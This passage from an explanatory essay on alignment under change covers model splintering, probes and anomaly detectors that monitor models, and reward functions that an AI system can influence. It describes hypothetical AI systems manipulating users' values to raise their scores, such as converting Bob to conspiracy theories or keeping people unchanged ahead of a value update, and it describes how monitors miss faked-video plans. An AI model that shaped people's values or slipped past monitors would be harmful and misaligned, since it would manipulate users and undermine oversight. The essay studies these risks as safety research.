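Suppose a court awards the diamond to the owner's former business partner and orders that it stay in the vault until he collects it. The ruling doesn't change the system's variables, its objective or the owner's wishes. φ still translates the state to "Inside the SmartVault", which still scores 10. But the owner gave that state a high score because any diamond in her vault had always belonged to her, and this one now belongs to her former partner.

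Stuart Armstrong named this problem model splintering in 2020. A concept splinters when features that used to occur together, and so could stand in for each other, start to occur separately. The concept in de Blanc's corridor example splits in the same way, but because the agent's model improved rather than because the world changed.

Tsatsos trained probes on prompts that could not be classified by alarming words alone, then tested them on a different benchmark, OR-Bench, which includes requests that only sound harmful. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the requests that merely sounded harmful. The models had not changed between the two tests. The probes had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm, which the new prompts separated from harm itself. The labels come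 from the benchmark's own moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be disputable.

The thresholds failed as well. An auditor who set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in the original data, and never rechecked it, would have caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in the new data.

Armstrong proposes that, because the old concept can be extended in more than one way, the system should work out several extensions that all fit the old cases and find where they disagree. In the vault example, "in the building" and "the owner's property" are two such extensions. A plan that keeps the diamond both in the building and in the owner's possession is safe under either. If a plan satisfies only one, the system should act cautiously or ask her.

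One way to find these extensions is to train several classifiers to agree on the old labelled cases and disagree as much as possible on new unlabelled ones. This works only if the new cases include some where the extensions give different answers. Infinitely many rules also fit the old cases, including absurd ones such as "in the building, unless it is a Tuesday next March". Unless some rules are excluded, the system would find disagreement everywhere and never act. The decision about which rules to exclude has to come from people or from natural concepts the system has already learned, and either can be wrong about a situation nobody has met before.

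### People come to want something else

Human values change with age, experience and argument, and an AI system that talks to people every day can change them too. If the system scores outcomes by the values people will hold afterwards, it can raise its score by making people easier to please.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes judging future outcomes by the values people hold now. His utility function has three arguments: the history from which the system learned its model of the world, the moment from which people's values are taken, and the outcome being judged. The system sets the second to the present. In effect, it takes its model of a person as she is today, lets that model explore a simulation of a possible future, and records a score for that future between 0 and 1. The system therefore can't raise the score by changing her later. For the same reason,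 it counts only people alive now, so it gains nothing by creating people who are easily satisfied. If it predicts that someone will be dead in the outcome being judged, that person's score is 0, which removes a reason to get rid of discontented people.

The simulation is also a translation into human terms. If it shows the modelled person an intact diamond when there is only a convincing picture of one, her score is as unreliable as the SmartVault owner's judgement of a faked video.

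Hibbard also thinks the values have to be updated. He considers it a greater risk to let powerful systems serve values that humanity has outgrown, and asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run the world today. His design therefore redefines the system's values regularly, and the system cannot decline. But it can still influence what people value when the update happens. If it maximises today's values and foresees the update, it has a reason to keep people as they are, since its successor will otherwise work towards something else.

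Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by replacing the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. Each action can change θ as well as the world, so the system can affect the person who judges it.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob originally scores each exposure at −100, but once converted he scores it at 100. Over three exposures, the total is −300 under his original values, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 under his values at each moment, and 300 under his final values. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system should leave him alone under his original values but convert him under either of the other two measures. The researchers compare eight ways of choosing which values to use.

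| Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores everyone the person was before the system changed them |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early values, and can make the later person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people outgrow those values |
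| The person's at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| A set that somebody has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Every set the person could come to have | Permits only what all of them rate at least as highly as inaction, which may be inaction itself |

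Scoring by initial values protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it will go on showing him conspiracy videos, and will draw him back if he begins to lose interest. Learning his values again may not help, because a converted Bob asks for more of the videos. Scoring by initial values can also put a person in conflict with his later values. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 points per step by the values he then has.

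The mathematics also doesn't show which kind of influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who dreads piano lessons but later wouldn't give them up, and in that case many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to identify the right objective from the formal structure of the problem. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

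The corresponding test compares how people's values develop with and without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence as this difference. The test needs a group of people who don't use the system, which may be hard to find once nearly everybody does.

### Responding to drift

The right response depends on which change has occurred. People can often identify the change from a file of old cases that records how they described each outcome, how they scored it and what the system chose.

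| What they find when they repeat the old cases | Likely change |
|---|---|
| The translator's output differs, but people describe the outcomes as before | The system's representations |
| The system chooses differently, but the translations and people's scores are the same | Its objective, or its beliefs about what its actions will do |
| Everything matches, but the system goes wrong on new cases | The environment, which may have exposed a goal that was always different |
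| People describe the outcomes as before but score them differently | Human utility |

Periodic re-fitting works best when the system's representations have drifted. The old labels must still be correct, because they tie the new variables to human concepts. If "safe" has split into several meanings since people labelled the cases, re-fitting will reproduce the ambiguity. Re-fitting also corrects only the map φ, so if V has changed, an accurate new φ can help people see that the system has a different objective, but it won't restore the old one. Developers can reduce the need for re-fitting by limiting drift during training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) keeps a dictionary of the original model frozen and uses it as a fixed set of coordinates for measuring and limiting the change in each feature. This requires the old features to remain a good description of the model, which the experiments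 on chat models make doubtful for some tokens.

The Alignment Research Center has proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines why a network produces an answer. In the cases people trust, the predicted video shows a diamond because the predictor represents a diamond in front of the camera. If a later plan leads to the same video through a different part of the computation, perhaps the part that models screens, the detector flags it, even if nobody knows what the unfamiliar mechanism is. But the network has to stay the same, or the trusted cases no longer show what is normal. If an alarm went off whenever an activation had moved as far as those Galichin and colleagues singled out, it would go off on 13% to 17% of tokens after ordinary chat training. The trusted cases must also be free of the fault. The CoinRun agent probably runs past a misplaced coin by the same mechanism that took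 it to every coin in training, so a detector would find nothing unusual. The detector would also miss a change in what the owner wants.

When a concept has split, the best response is to defer to people wherever candidate translations disagree, since choosing between readings may be a judgement of value. This works only if the candidates include a correct one. If every candidate treats the faked video as a safe diamond, they agree and the system asks nobody. The system must also be able to put the question in terms people understand. It does this using the undisputed parts of φ, so those parts must still be accurate. Finally, the system must not have shifted people's judgement. Asking Bob whether he minds conspiracy videos is informative before the system has shown him any, but much less so after a year of them. If he recorded his view beforehand, he can see that it has changed, but the record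 doesn't settle which view he should follow.
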